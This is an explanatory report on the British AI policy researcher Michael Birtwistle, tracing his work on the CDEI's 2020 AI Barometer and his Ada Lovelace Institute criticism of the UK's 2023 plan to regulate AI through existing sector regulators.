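# Michael Birtwistle: from UK government data policy to the Ada Lovelace Institute

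## His career and the institutions he worked for

Michael Birtwistle is a British policy researcher who works on the law and regulation of artificial intelligence. He first worked in government, at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which advised ministers on data and AI. He later joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, where he became Associate Director for law and policy. His work is of interest mainly because he helped advise the government on how to govern AI and then, after moving to the institute, criticised the plan the government adopted.

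His earlier jobs had little to do with technology. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's profile of him, he worked on civil justice at the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, and on charities' role in delivering public services at the National Council for Voluntary Organisations (NCVO). The profile doesn't date either job, but it works backwards from his present post and mentions NCVO before the Law Society, so he probably worked at the Law Society first.

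### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in the Autumn Budget of 2017 and set it up the next year. The CDEI's *Two year review* (2021) puts its staff at 3 in 2018 and 46 in 2021, and its annual budget at £2.5 million in 2019/20 and £4.5 million in 2021/22. The CDEI had published 12 reports by mid-2021, including long reviews of online targeting (the systems that decide which posts and adverts a person sees) and of bias in algorithmic decisions. Another, which Birtwistle helped to write, was the AI Barometer of June 2020, a survey of AI's opportunities, risks and governance problems. The staff also advised on the NHS contact-tracing app during the pandemic, and by 2021 they were helping Police Scotland to govern its use of data-driven technology and the Ministry of Defence to write ethical principles for AI.

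The CDEI was an advisory body with no legal power to make rules, demand documents from companies or fine anyone. After studying online targeting, its staff concluded that somebody needed the power to obtain information from the large platforms and audit their algorithms, but they could only recommend that a regulator be given that power. By the centre's own account, the government took up "the spirit" of the recommendations in its draft Online Safety Bill. The centre also advised the regulators for communications, data protection and competition to coordinate their work, and those regulators have since founded a joint forum. It is hard to judge how much of either outcome the CDEI caused, because the source is the CDEI's review of its own work.

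The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also had limited independence, because it sat inside a government department, although it had its own board and chair (Roger Taylor, until July 2021). Ian Murray, a minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that the centre was still part of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) at the end of the 2022–23 financial year (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025). It then moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The remit stayed the same, according to another of Murray's answers on Parallel Parliament, although the centre's functions had changed over the years.

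In January 2025 the department broke up the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The unit's last blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), lists where everyone went. The people working on responsible AI in the public sector joined the Government Digital Service. Those working on AI assurance (checks on whether an AI system is safe, fair and lawful) joined a new AI Opportunities Unit. The team that studied public attitudes joined a digital inclusion team.

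Eighteen months later, under a new Prime Minister, the government also decided to abolish the parent department, DSIT, and share out its functions. The *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) describes the change as putting technology where it can have "the most direct impact". Penketh, in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, lists digital inclusion among the new duties of DCMS. The public attitudes team may therefore have returned to DCMS, where the CDEI used to sit.

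### What he did there, and when

Accounts of Birtwistle's job at the CDEI vary. An undated profile by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Michael Birtwistle*, gives his title as "Policy Adviser". AI Summit London's conference page, *Michael Birtwisle* (the organisers misspelt his surname), describes him as an adviser, "AI Barometer lead" and a lead author of the first Barometer. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a larger role, saying that he "led" the centre's regulatory workstream, advised on how to build responsible innovation into important government publications on AI governance, and wrote the Barometer.

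These descriptions are broadly consistent, since an adviser in an office of a few dozen people could easily run a strand of work. The only real difference concerns the Barometer, where "a lead author" is the safer wording because it allows that colleagues may have shared the role. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) repeats the institute's wording on its speaker page, *Michael Birtwistle*. So did the chair who introduced him to MPs and peers in October 2025, at the hearing recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Neither counts as independent confirmation.

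Lord Young of Norwood Green made a larger claim at a House of Lords hearing in October 2023, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). He said he had noticed that Birtwistle "led" the CDEI itself. Birtwistle replied that he "did work at" the centre and did not speak for it in any capacity, but he did not describe his old job. Nothing else supports Lord Young's version, and the most likely explanation is that he had shortened the line about the regulatory workstream.

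The last firmly dated record of Birtwistle at the CDEI is the Barometer of June 2020, and he was publishing at the Ada Lovelace Institute by June 2023, so he moved between those dates. He probably stayed at the CDEI for a while after the Barometer came out, since the AI Summit London page lists him under his government title as the speaker for a talk called "Getting Regulation Right: Lessons from the AI Barometer". The talk has no reliable date. The page's header advertises the June 2024 summit, but he had been at the institute for at least a year by then, so the header is probably from a later edition of the event.

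His work with the OECD also dates from his time in government. The OECD listed him as a member of its Expert Group on AI risk and accountability, with "Government" as his stakeholder type. The subject was close to the CDEI's concerns. More than 50 countries, including the UK, had adopted the OECD's AI principles, and the CDEI argued in its 2021 review that putting such principles into practice was now the harder job. A second OECD page gives the same job title but lists no working group. Neither page mentions the Ada Lovelace Institute, and nothing there indicates that he stayed in the group after leaving government. His membership alone doesn't show what he contributed.

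### The plan he went on to criticise

The UK has no single AI law. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) explains that existing regulators apply the laws they already enforce, such as those on data protection, product safety and employment, to AI in their own fields. The white paper of March 2023, a formal statement of government policy, proposed to build on this arrangement. Regulators would apply five principles to AI: safety, fairness, transparency, accountability and contestability (people's ability to challenge decisions that affect them). Ministers would not legislate at first. A central government team would support the regulators, look for gaps between their remits and help them interpret the principles consistently. That was a large job because the UK had more than 95 regulators, as Katherine Holden of techUK, the technology trade association, told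 the Communications and Digital Committee. The argument for the plan is that risk depends on use. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, who gave evidence alongside Holden and Birtwistle, observed that a language model writing poetry carries different risks from one recommending medical treatment. He thought existing regulators might be best placed to design any new measures for such use-specific risks.

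The CDEI, Birtwistle's old office, had recommended much the same approach two years before the white paper. Its 2021 review favoured helping regulators deal with AI in their own sectors over creating a single new AI regulator. Birtwistle later criticised this approach without rejecting it outright. He told the Lords that regulating AI close to the point of use had "a lot of advantages", but he complained that the UK lacked the conditions to make it work.

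Foundation models made the plan harder to carry out. These are general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a foundation model as one trained on a large amount of data that can perform many distinct tasks and fit into many other systems. The company that develops the model is called upstream, and the companies that use it or build products on it are called downstream. If a bank and a recruitment firm build on the same flawed model, the flaw reaches both of them. The bank's regulator can question the bank but may have no power over the developer, and the recruitment firm may have no specialist regulator at all. The white paper dealt mainly with the use of AI and offered less on its development, and much of the disagreement between Birtwistle and the government comes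 from this gap.

The basic arrangement has lasted. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the UK as "less cautious than the EU but more willing to address risks than the US". In September 2026, however, a government spokesperson conceded that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient". The next month the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A dedicated AI law is still some way off. The government plans to seek international agreement on safeguards first, through its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI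 regulation* (2026).

### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, founded and funds the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute's stated mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. It has no more legal power than the CDEI had, and it also depends on persuading people who have power. The institute is not part of government, so Birtwistle could disagree in public more freely than he could at the CDEI, which was part of the government whose policy it advised on.

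As an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, Birtwistle is responsible for its work on the legal, regulatory and other tools for governing AI and data, mainly in the UK and the EU. This work combines research with a good deal of lobbying. According to the institute's account of its law and policy work in 2023, staff published advice before that year's AI summit urging the organisers to look beyond "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. They wrote a briefing on other industries with safety-based regulation and used it in discussions with policymakers, including Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary. They also gave evidence to the Commons committee on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which they regarded as deregulatory, and briefed MPs and peers on possible amendments.

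That record covers the institute's work and does not show who did which part. The same is true of the reports. *New rules?*, an October 2024 study of what AI regulation can learn from other high-tech sectors, is featured on both Birtwistle's profile and his colleague's. Other items are plainly his own. He commented by name in an Ada Lovelace Institute statement (2024) on the government's response to its white paper consultation. In his New Statesman article, *The government must move more quickly on AI regulation*, he compared AI to new cars, which nobody would design without road safety laws. His evidence to Parliament in 2023 and 2025 is also his own, although he gave it as the institute's representative.

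He also speaks at professional conferences. The chair of the Lords committee mentioned in October 2023 that she had recently sat on a panel with him. The IAPP, whose members work in privacy and data protection, lists three appearances: the opening session of its 2024 UK data protection conference, a session on the future of biometrics at the same event in 2025, and "Who is L(AI)able?: Operational AI Liability" at its European AI governance conference that year. Deciding who is liable when an AI system harms somebody is difficult because one company may develop the model, another may turn it into a product and a third may use that product on the public. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm.

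The latest dated confirmation that Birtwistle holds his post is from 29 October 2025, when he appeared as a witness before the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The witness list in the uncorrected transcript gives his employer as the "Ada Lovelace Foundation", but the chair used the correct name when introducing him. The institute's undated profile of him is in the present tense, and the newest work it features is from May 2025. He may well still have been there in December 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

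## The AI Barometer and his work in government

Under its terms of reference, the CDEI was to look out for opportunities and risks in the use of AI, and to find gaps in the national response. It tried to do this for several parts of the economy at once in the *AI Barometer* (2020), a 150-page report. Birtwistle led the project and was a lead author. The CDEI published the report under its own name, so it is impossible to tell which parts he wrote. Despite its title, the report covered most uses of data, from credit scores to smart meters, as well as machine learning.

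### How the Barometer ranked risks

The team started with five sectors: energy and utilities, finance, criminal justice, health and social care, and digital and social media. They chose sectors that differed in how much personal data they used, how far they had digitised and how they were regulated. They then read the policy and academic literature and interviewed experts to list the harms and benefits AI might bring to each sector over the next three years. This produced about 25 risks and 10 opportunities per sector (CDEI 2020, methodology chapter).

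The team described each risk in a sentence or two about a specific event. One risk on the criminal justice list is that facial recognition systems collect and keep data on people beyond what the police immediately need. When the same risk appeared in several sectors, the team kept most of the wording identical so that they could compare how it ranked in each.

Next they recruited a panel of 25 to 30 specialists for each sector, drawn from government, regulators, industry, universities and civil society (campaigners, consumer bodies and think tanks). The total is given as "over 100" experts in the report but "over 120" on the web page that introduces it, the CDEI's *AI Barometer 2020* (2020). Five such panels would have at least 125 members, which fits the higher figure. The report's figure may be lower because only about 17 to 20 members of each panel filled in the surveys.

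Ranking 25 risks at once is hard, so panellists compared two at a time. The team noted that people are better at comparing two things than at scoring each on its own. In one survey, panellists chose the risk that was more likely to occur within three years. If two risks seemed equally likely, perhaps because both were already happening, they picked the one whose effects would arrive sooner. In another survey, they chose the risk that would cause more harm.

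Across all ten surveys the panellists made over 4,700 choices, or about 25 per person per survey. A list of 25 risks contains 300 possible pairs, so each person saw only a small share of them. The survey platform, No More Marking, used a statistical model to combine everybody's answers into one ranking, with a score from 0 to 100 for each risk. The team then multiplied each risk's likelihood score by its impact score to get a combined ranking.

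Suppose ten panellists compare every pair of three risks, so that each risk appears in 20 comparisons per survey. In a simplified version of the real model that only counts wins, the risk with the fewest wins scores 0, the one with the most scores 100, and the third falls in between.

| Risk (illustration only) | Likelihood: wins | Likelihood: score | Impact: wins | Impact: score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
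| Biased reoffending scores | 14 | 100 | 13 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Bad legal advice from a chatbot | 13 | 91 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyberattack on the courts | 3 | 0 | 16 | 100 | 0 |

A likelihood score of 0 means only that the panel thought a cyberattack the least likely of the three risks, not that one cannot happen. But multiplying by 0 gives 0 whatever the impact score, so the risk that the panel considered most harmful ranks joint last.

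The real lists were much longer, which softens this effect, but multiplication still favours risks that score fairly high on both measures. The criminal justice panel's top two risks for impact were the entrenchment of "over-policing", in which biased algorithms direct police to communities they have unfairly targeted, and insufficient human oversight. Neither made the combined top five. The finance panel's top risk for impact, under-resourced regulators, also missed that panel's combined top five. The CDEI printed the separate lists beside the combined one, and in the criminal justice chapter it set aside high-impact, low-likelihood risks for contingency planning.

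The last step was a workshop for each sector, with about 20 to 30 people. Participants challenged the survey results and discussed three of the highest-scoring risks in detail. They also voted on how large the benefit of each opportunity was and how hard it would be to achieve, and discussed how well existing rules were working.

### What the experts thought

The easier opportunities mostly involved saving time and money: automating back-office work, improving customer service and freeing professionals for tasks that need judgement. The harder ones included planning a low-carbon energy system, tracking threats to public health and making court decisions fairer. These tended to need cooperation between many organisations and complex data about people, and they affected people's lives directly. The CDEI's chair, Roger Taylor, concluded in his foreword that the harder opportunities were unlikely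 to be realised without government support and a clear national policy.

The evidence for this division is weaker than the evidence on risks. The team had no suitable platform for running live paired comparisons, so participants gave each opportunity its own score. Their scores varied widely, which left many averages near the middle of the scale. People had also added new opportunities during the workshops, and there wasn't time to make sure everyone understood them all.

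The three risks with the highest combined scores in each sector were:

| Sector | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Facial recognition eroding privacy in public | Lack of explainability | Biased algorithmic decisions |
| Financial services | Algorithmic bias | Higher-impact cyberattacks | Lack of explainability |
| Health and social care | Higher-impact cyberattacks | Algorithmic bias | Health inequalities worsened by missing data |
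| Digital and social media | Political micro-targeting | Market power of platforms | Misinformation and disinformation |
| Energy and utilities | Under-resourced regulators | Higher-impact cyberattacks | Public benefits lost by underusing data and AI |

Bias ranked high in almost every sector. One example in the report is a West Midlands trial of an AI system for reading scans, which its developers had trained mainly on Hungarian patients. Other common concerns were that people could not find out how a system reached its decision (a lack of explainability), that regulators did not have enough money or expertise, and that organisations collected and used people's data without their meaningful agreement (failed consent). The panels rated failed consent a high or medium risk in all five sectors, which the CDEI found more surprising than the result for bias.

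Some panels worried as much about too little AI as about too much. The energy experts feared that unused data would make it harder to cut emissions. In health, where delay can lead to deaths, panellists rated the impact of many privacy risks lower than panels in other sectors did. They also thought social care was missing out because its data was much poorer than the health service's.

The findings on governance are the closest to Birtwistle's later work. Panellists said it was often unclear which regulator was responsible for AI, especially in sectors with several regulators, such as healthcare. Some finance firms were deciding for themselves what counted as a fair algorithm, and the finance panel, many of whose members came from such firms, thought this neither reasonable nor desirable. The panel also thought it much more serious if regulators could not examine an algorithm than if customers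 did not know about it. The CDEI cautiously suggested that the experts trusted regulation more than consumer pressure.

The CDEI concluded overall that poor data, uncoordinated policy and a lack of transparency all contributed to a more basic problem, public distrust. The reasoning is that people will not use or share data with a technology they distrust, and companies that expect a backlash will not invest. This is plausible, but the risk surveys did not test it, because they covered which harms were likely and serious, not what holds innovation back. Loss of trust in AI was itself a major risk only in certain sectors, such as health and energy.

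### The launch

Birtwistle presented the results at an online launch on 18 June 2020. Future Care Capital's *CDEI AI Barometer virtual launch event* (2020) lists him among the speakers as "AI Barometer Lead", and Computer Weekly's *AI bias and privacy issues require more than clever tech* reported his remarks. He said that the opportunities were not all equal, and that some of the harder ones would bring large benefits. His examples were decarbonisation, understanding public health risks and automated support for less biased decisions. He said these all relied on complex data about people and directly affected those people. He warned that the biggest benefits were unlikely to come "without overcoming the barriers". Taylor made the same point in the foreword, so it reflects the centre's position at least as much as Birtwistle's own.

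Two other speakers went further. Cathryn Ross, who chaired the Regulatory Horizons Council, said that AI cut across industries and needed a fundamentally different, coordinated approach to regulation. After leaving government, Birtwistle made gaps between regulators a theme of his own work. Areeq Chowdhury, the founder of the think tank WebRoots Democracy, said that discrimination built up from many policies over time and that the problem was wider than the accuracy of facial recognition.

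### How much weight the rankings can bear

The Barometer ranks expert opinion and does not measure harm, as the team acknowledged in a passage headed "Perception vs Reality". They responded that the workshops would provide context for the CDEI's own assessment of the risks, and that staff did further research to verify what panellists told them.

This is only a partial answer, because most people at the workshops had already completed the surveys. Discussion could show why a panel had voted as it did, as when the health panel spent a long time on its low ranking for inaccurate AI, but it was less likely to correct a mistake that the whole panel shared. The surveys' reliability score has the same limitation. It averaged 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the CDEI treats 0.7 as good, but the score measures how consistent the answers were, so a panel that agreed on something false would still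 score well.

The results also depend on who sat on the panels. The team tried to balance them by inviting similar numbers from each type of organisation, and considered surveying more people in future and then adjusting the results for balance. The acknowledgements in the CDEI report list a wide range of organisations, including Google, Facebook, Barclays and BP as well as Liberty, Big Brother Watch and Citizens Advice. They also name Florian Ostmann, who later gave evidence to the Lords alongside Birtwistle. But the list combines panellists with people consulted in the wider research and doesn't sort them by sector, so outsiders cannot check the balance of any one panel. The panels had no places for ordinary members of the public, although consumer groups and campaigners could speak for some of them.

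Panellists complained that "impact" in the survey could mean harm to one person or to society as a whole, and some found it hard to separate how likely a risk was from how often it would occur. Panellists also suggested checking whether answers were consistent, since someone who ranks A above B and B above C should also rank A above C. The team thought that next time they might draft the risk statements with the panels.

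Each score is also relative to the other risks in the same sector. Bias in finance could therefore score highly and still be less serious than a low-scoring risk in criminal justice.

The team deliberately described risks at the point where somebody uses AI in a particular setting, such as policing. This made the results easy for sector regulators to use, but it later became clear that the approach was poor at finding problems that begin with the developer of a general-purpose model and spread to many sectors. The Barometer's three-year horizon ended in about 2023, just as foundation models were becoming a central problem for regulators.

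### The second edition and the regulatory workstream

The CDEI published a second Barometer on 17 December 2021, covering transport and logistics, recruitment and workforce management, and education. It again used a comparative survey, with over 80 panellists, according to the CDEI's *AI Barometer 2021* (2021). Bias and failed consent were again among the top common risks, joined by inaccurate tools and a lack of transparency about how organisations used AI and data. Accuracy had ranked near the bottom of the common risks in 2020, but the 2020 Barometer covered different sectors, so the higher ranking doesn't show that experts had changed their minds.

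This time the CDEI also commissioned a survey of 965 businesses, which gave it evidence from outside the expert panels. The CDEI's *New research reveals the most pressing opportunities and barriers to trustworthy innovation* reports that 70% of businesses wanted more information on the law about collecting, using and sharing data. Among those that used data-driven technology extensively, 87% wanted free or subsidised legal help interpreting regulation. In the CDEI's *Addressing barriers to responsible innovation* (2021), the experts made a similar point about demand for guidance that would spare companies from having to be "detectives in case law". The survey therefore supports the finding about unclear rules, but it provides little evidence of how the public experiences AI.

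It is unclear whether Birtwistle worked on this edition. Neither the official page nor the press release mentions him, and AI Summit London credits him only with the first Barometer.

His other known responsibility at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was its regulatory workstream. The Ada Lovelace Institute doesn't name the government publications he advised on there. Two obvious candidates are the National AI Strategy, which the centre was helping the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, to develop in July 2021, and the forthcoming white paper on AI regulation, which it was helping with by that December. Work on either would fit the institute's description, but no source connects him by name with either document. If he did work on the white paper, he advised on an early stage of the plan he later criticised.

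## His criticism of the plan to rely on existing regulators, 2023 to 2024

Birtwistle began criticising the white paper about a week after it came out. In the New Statesman he praised ministers for accepting the value of regulation, but objected that they were giving regulators new principles without new legal powers. Ministers had argued that any law passed now would soon be out of date. He replied that a law could be short and general, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, which doesn't slow innovation in cars.

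The comparison is only partly convincing. Drivers keep to the left because a crash would hurt them too, whereas an AI developer may gain by disclosing less than its rivals. A law on AI would therefore need inspectors and penalties as well as a simple rule. He was more convincing when he pointed out that there were many options between the UK's plan and the EU's much stricter AI Act.

On 13 June 2023 he and a colleague, Matt Davies, published a blog post setting three tests for the plan: coverage, capability and urgency. The institute would apply these tests when it analysed the white paper, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023). The full analysis, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), followed in July. Davies wrote it, with "substantive contributions" from Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve, so it is best read as the institute's position, which Birtwistle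 helped to form and later defended in Parliament.

The institute held two roundtables, whose participants included DeepMind, Ofcom, the Trades Union Congress and the consumer group Which?. It also commissioned a legal analysis from the law firm AWO and drew on a national survey, in which 62% of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. The resulting 18 recommendations would have kept the government's plan and repaired it. The institute had itself proposed central support for regulators in 2021, and it thought the UK could still lead the world with a context-based model. Birtwistle likewise began his comment at the launch, quoted in UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute sets three tests for AI regulation*, by agreeing that the UK had a unique opportunity.

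### Coverage

On coverage, the institute thought the five principles would not reach the whole economy, because the areas where the UK has historically had strong regulators only partly overlap with those where AI can do serious harm. Finance and pharmaceuticals have well-resourced regulators, but much of retail has none. Nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment, even within regulated industries. Schools and police forces answer to an uneven network of regulators, and central government departments often have no regulator when they administer benefits or look for tax fraud.

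AWO tested the existing protections on three invented cases. An employer uses AI to manage shifts, a lender analyses biometric data (measurements of a person's body or behaviour) in a mortgage application, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gives benefits advice through a chatbot. The lawyers rated what would happen if each system caused harm:

| Case | Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Could the person find out about it? | Is there a legal right to redress? | Could the person use that right in practice? |
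|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift management | Unlikely | Low to medium chance | Medium | No |
| Mortgage application | Medium chance | Poor chance | Good | Yes |
| DWP chatbot | Very unlikely | Poor chance | Medium | Yes |

The mortgage applicant does best because finance has a regulator with strong powers and a free ombudsman. A worker would have to bring a civil claim or go to an employment tribunal, which takes time and money. These ratings are lawyers' judgements about three hypothetical cases, and they assume that Parliament would pass the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill as it then stood. They illustrate the gap but don't measure how common it is. The mortgage case also partly supports the government's plan, since it suggests that a strong existing regulator can handle AI fairly well.

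The institute wanted ministers to rethink that bill, which would have lifted the ban on many kinds of fully automated decision and replaced it with weaker safeguards, such as a means of contesting the result. It asked the government to explain how the principles would apply where no regulator existed, and suggested options such as a "backstop regulator". It also proposed piloting an AI ombudsman, who would help people with complaints and tell the government what kinds of harm they were reporting.

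An ombudsman can only help people who know something has gone wrong. AWO's mortgage applicant could already go to an ombudsman, but would still have struggled to discover that the algorithm had treated them unfairly. The proposal therefore depends on people also receiving more meaningful information about decisions that affect them, which the institute called for separately.

### Capability

Capability referred to whether regulators had the powers, staff and money to apply the principles. Under the white paper, they had no legal obligation to do so at first. The institute feared that a regulator would set the principles aside whenever they seemed to conflict with its statutory duties. The government had acknowledged that some regulators might lack the legal basis even to consider them.

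Ministers said they might later introduce a duty to "have regard" to the principles. The institute thought this too weak, because a regulator could comply by saying it had considered them. It recommended a duty backed by regular reports to Parliament against set measures of progress. It also wanted the government to explore giving regulators a common set of powers, including powers over developers. Education regulators, for example, could not compel organisations to publish data or provide it to users. The institute's benchmark for funding was the regulation of industries such as aviation, medicines and nuclear power, which received tens of millions of pounds or more a year.

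Other critics wanted stronger measures. In *Written evidence for the Office for Artificial Intelligence*, Ann Kristin Glenster (2023) of the University of Cambridge warned that people would see a duty to have regard to the principles as a tick-box exercise. She wanted Parliament to make the principles mandatory, with fines for organisations that ignored them. But she too thought it sensible to work through established regulators. Like Birtwistle, she disagreed with ministers mostly about legal force.

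### Urgency

The government expected to have the first version of its framework in place by mid-2024. The institute accepted that this timetable would normally be reasonable, but companies were already building foundation models into search engines, office software and language-learning apps. Bad practices would be harder to correct once people relied on those products.

It therefore asked the government to set aside parliamentary time for a law on foundation models. It also wanted developers to report to the government on their training data, internal audits and supply chains, and suggested they could give notice before large training runs. Until a law passed, developers could report under voluntary agreements or contracts, and the government's new Foundation Model Taskforce could run small pilot projects, such as a national record of harms and failures involving AI.

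The institute also hoped to calm the argument between people worried about present harms, such as biased hiring software, and people worried about extreme risks from future systems. It argued that both problems needed the same institutions, above all regulators able to examine developers. This is true of some measures, such as notice of a large training run, which could help officials prepare for both kinds of risk. But a power to examine developers does little for a worker whose employer misuses a sound scheduling system, so the gaps in coverage would remain.

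### The Lords hearing

Birtwistle put these arguments to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October 2023, two weeks before the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He appeared alongside Katherine Holden of techUK and Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute. Both of their organisations had worked with the Nuffield Foundation to establish the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018.

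He accepted the case for regulating AI close to where people use it, but said the approach had "pretty high conditions for success". Regulators needed enough money and power, and they had to coordinate and cover every area where AI was likely to matter. He told the peers that the UK fell short on coverage, for example in recruitment and in benefits and tax administration.

Birtwistle said the "big gap" was that most regulators could not reach the companies that develop foundation models. He named the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) as an exception because it can look all the way up the supply chain. Using the MHRA as his example, he argued that even a regulator with that power could solve only part of the problem.

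Suppose a company builds a medical device on a foundation model that discriminates against some patients. The MHRA can tell the model's developer that the model must not discriminate when used in medical devices. The developer might then correct only the version supplied to device makers, leaving the fault in the original model, which a recruitment firm or a benefits office might use. The MHRA has no authority over either of them and cannot require the developer to correct the original, though the developer may choose to. Stronger powers for each regulator would therefore not be enough if each could use them only within its own field.

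Holden, whose organisation represents about 1,000 technology companies, defended the white paper as proportionate. She said sector regulators were well placed to spot gaps because they knew the rules in their own fields and how companies there were using the technology. She thought many already had enough power over language models, and gave the example of the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which had recently issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its AI chatbot. She wanted a detailed review of the new risks before Parliament gave anyone more powers. She also thought the UK's approach could adapt as the technology changed, whereas the EU had been "scrambling around" to update its draft law when generative AI arrived.

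Her point about the EU is a good reason to avoid writing too much technical detail into a law. But it doesn't address the problem in recruitment, which has no dedicated regulator to do the adapting. Birtwistle also thought her claim about powers was true of only perhaps five or six regulators, mostly digital ones, and said dozens of others lacked such powers. Even Ofcom, the communications regulator, had different powers in each of its fields and could not use them wherever it liked.

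Ostmann broadly welcomed the white paper too. He argued that plenty of existing law already applied to language models, even if it wasn't written for them. Rules on fake customer reviews, for example, depend on the effect on consumers, not on the technology a company uses. He also reminded the peers that some existing regulators, such as the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), already work across the whole economy. The choice was therefore not simply between narrow specialists and one AI regulator.

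On developers, though, Ostmann largely supported Birtwistle. He explained that the financial regulator can hold a bank responsible for its chatbot, but the bank may be unable to check the underlying model unless the developer provides information. The CMA and ICO can go to the developer directly, but only about issues within their remits, such as competition or data protection. Problems outside both groups' powers might go unaddressed. Ostmann thought there might at least be value in transparency or reporting requirements for developers, and he preferred a shared system to one in which every regulator had to "knock on companies' doors".

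All three witnesses agreed that regulators needed more money and that the central government team would be essential for coordinating them. Holden agreed that Birtwistle's figure of tens of millions of pounds a year was roughly right. She wanted the central team to be independent of ministers, and Birtwistle saw few disadvantages to that. Ostmann said regulators had made the same request when his institute interviewed them. Birtwistle added that the team needed a formal route back to policymakers, because regulators cannot fix gaps outside their powers. For instance, the licensing system for human drivers makes little sense for self-driving cars.

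Birtwistle did not call for a new AI regulator. He told the committee that the institute had taken no position on whether the missing functions should go to a new body, the central team or existing regulators. The July report had likewise offered a backstop regulator only as an option. Taking no position made his criticism easier to accept for people who disliked the idea of a new regulator, but it left him without an answer to Lord Kamall's question at the start of the session about who would hold a powerful new AI regulator to account.

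### What the committee did with his evidence

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024. The committee cited the hearing for the view, which it attributed to the Ada Lovelace Institute and techUK, that the central teams were key to the white paper's success and needed good funding. In a footnote, it also cited the June blog post as one of several sources for concerns about a patchwork of rules. Both references credit the institute without naming Birtwistle.

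On legislation, the committee was closer to the government. It supported the government's overall approach and rejected extensive new legislation aimed solely at large language models, because it thought the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too high. But it wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and powers for some regulators to investigate and punish companies. It thought relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be "naïve". These conclusions are close to the institute's, but the committee heard from 41 expert witnesses and read over 900 pages of written evidence, so it would be wrong to credit Birtwistle with the conclusions.

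Some of the best evidence for his argument about capability comes from the committee's own research. When the committee asked ten regulators about their staff, Ofcom had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. When regulators gave evidence in November 2023, eight months after the white paper, they did not seem to know what was happening with the central teams meant to help them.

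### "All eyes, no hands"

A few days after the Lords report, the government published its response to the white paper consultation. In an Ada Lovelace Institute statement of 7 February, Birtwistle began by crediting the government with strengthening its light-touch approach as general-purpose AI emerged, and with acknowledging that AI was already causing harm. He also welcomed the new AI Safety Institute, the work on standards and the central team assessing AI risks.

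He complained that the approach was "all eyes, no hands". He said the government had become much better at spotting risks but had not given itself the power or resources to prevent them, or to respond effectively once they had caused harm. It still depended on the goodwill of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta. The response also proposed nothing for the workplace or for benefits and tax administration, the gaps he had described to the Lords. He argued that ministers should not wait for a scandal like the Post Office's, in which faulty software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of sub-postmasters.

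He compared the £10 million of new money for regulators with the "hundreds of millions" a year that the UK spends on safety in other critical industries. Four months earlier he had spoken of tens of millions, which seems to describe individual regulators. The two figures may be compatible, since "hundreds of millions" could be a total for several industries, but his statement gives no breakdown. The comparison is also not exact, because the £10 million added to the budgets of regulators that already had some AI staff. The sum was still small, since an equal split among the UK's 90 or so regulators would give each about £110,000, enough to employ one or two specialists for a year.

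In its white paper, the UK government (2023) had justified holding back on legislation by warning that a rigid approach could stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI. The minister told the Lords committee that he had no "philosophical objection" to legislation and expected binding requirements eventually, but that a non-statutory approach let the government respond more flexibly for now. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the plan. She also put total funding for AI innovation and regulation at over £100 million.

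Ministers were now open to legislating once certain conditions were met. Birtwistle thought this risked being "too little, too late", because a bill would probably take a year or more to become law, and ChatGPT had gone from obscurity to mass use in about that time. His argument about timing is persuasive, since ministers could have prepared a bill while they kept studying the risks. He was less careful in claiming that the evidence showed "only hard rules" would make companies comply, as he cited no evidence for this in the statement. The companies' support for the plan shows that they were comfortable with voluntary commitments, but it doesn't show that they would keep them when doing so became expensive.

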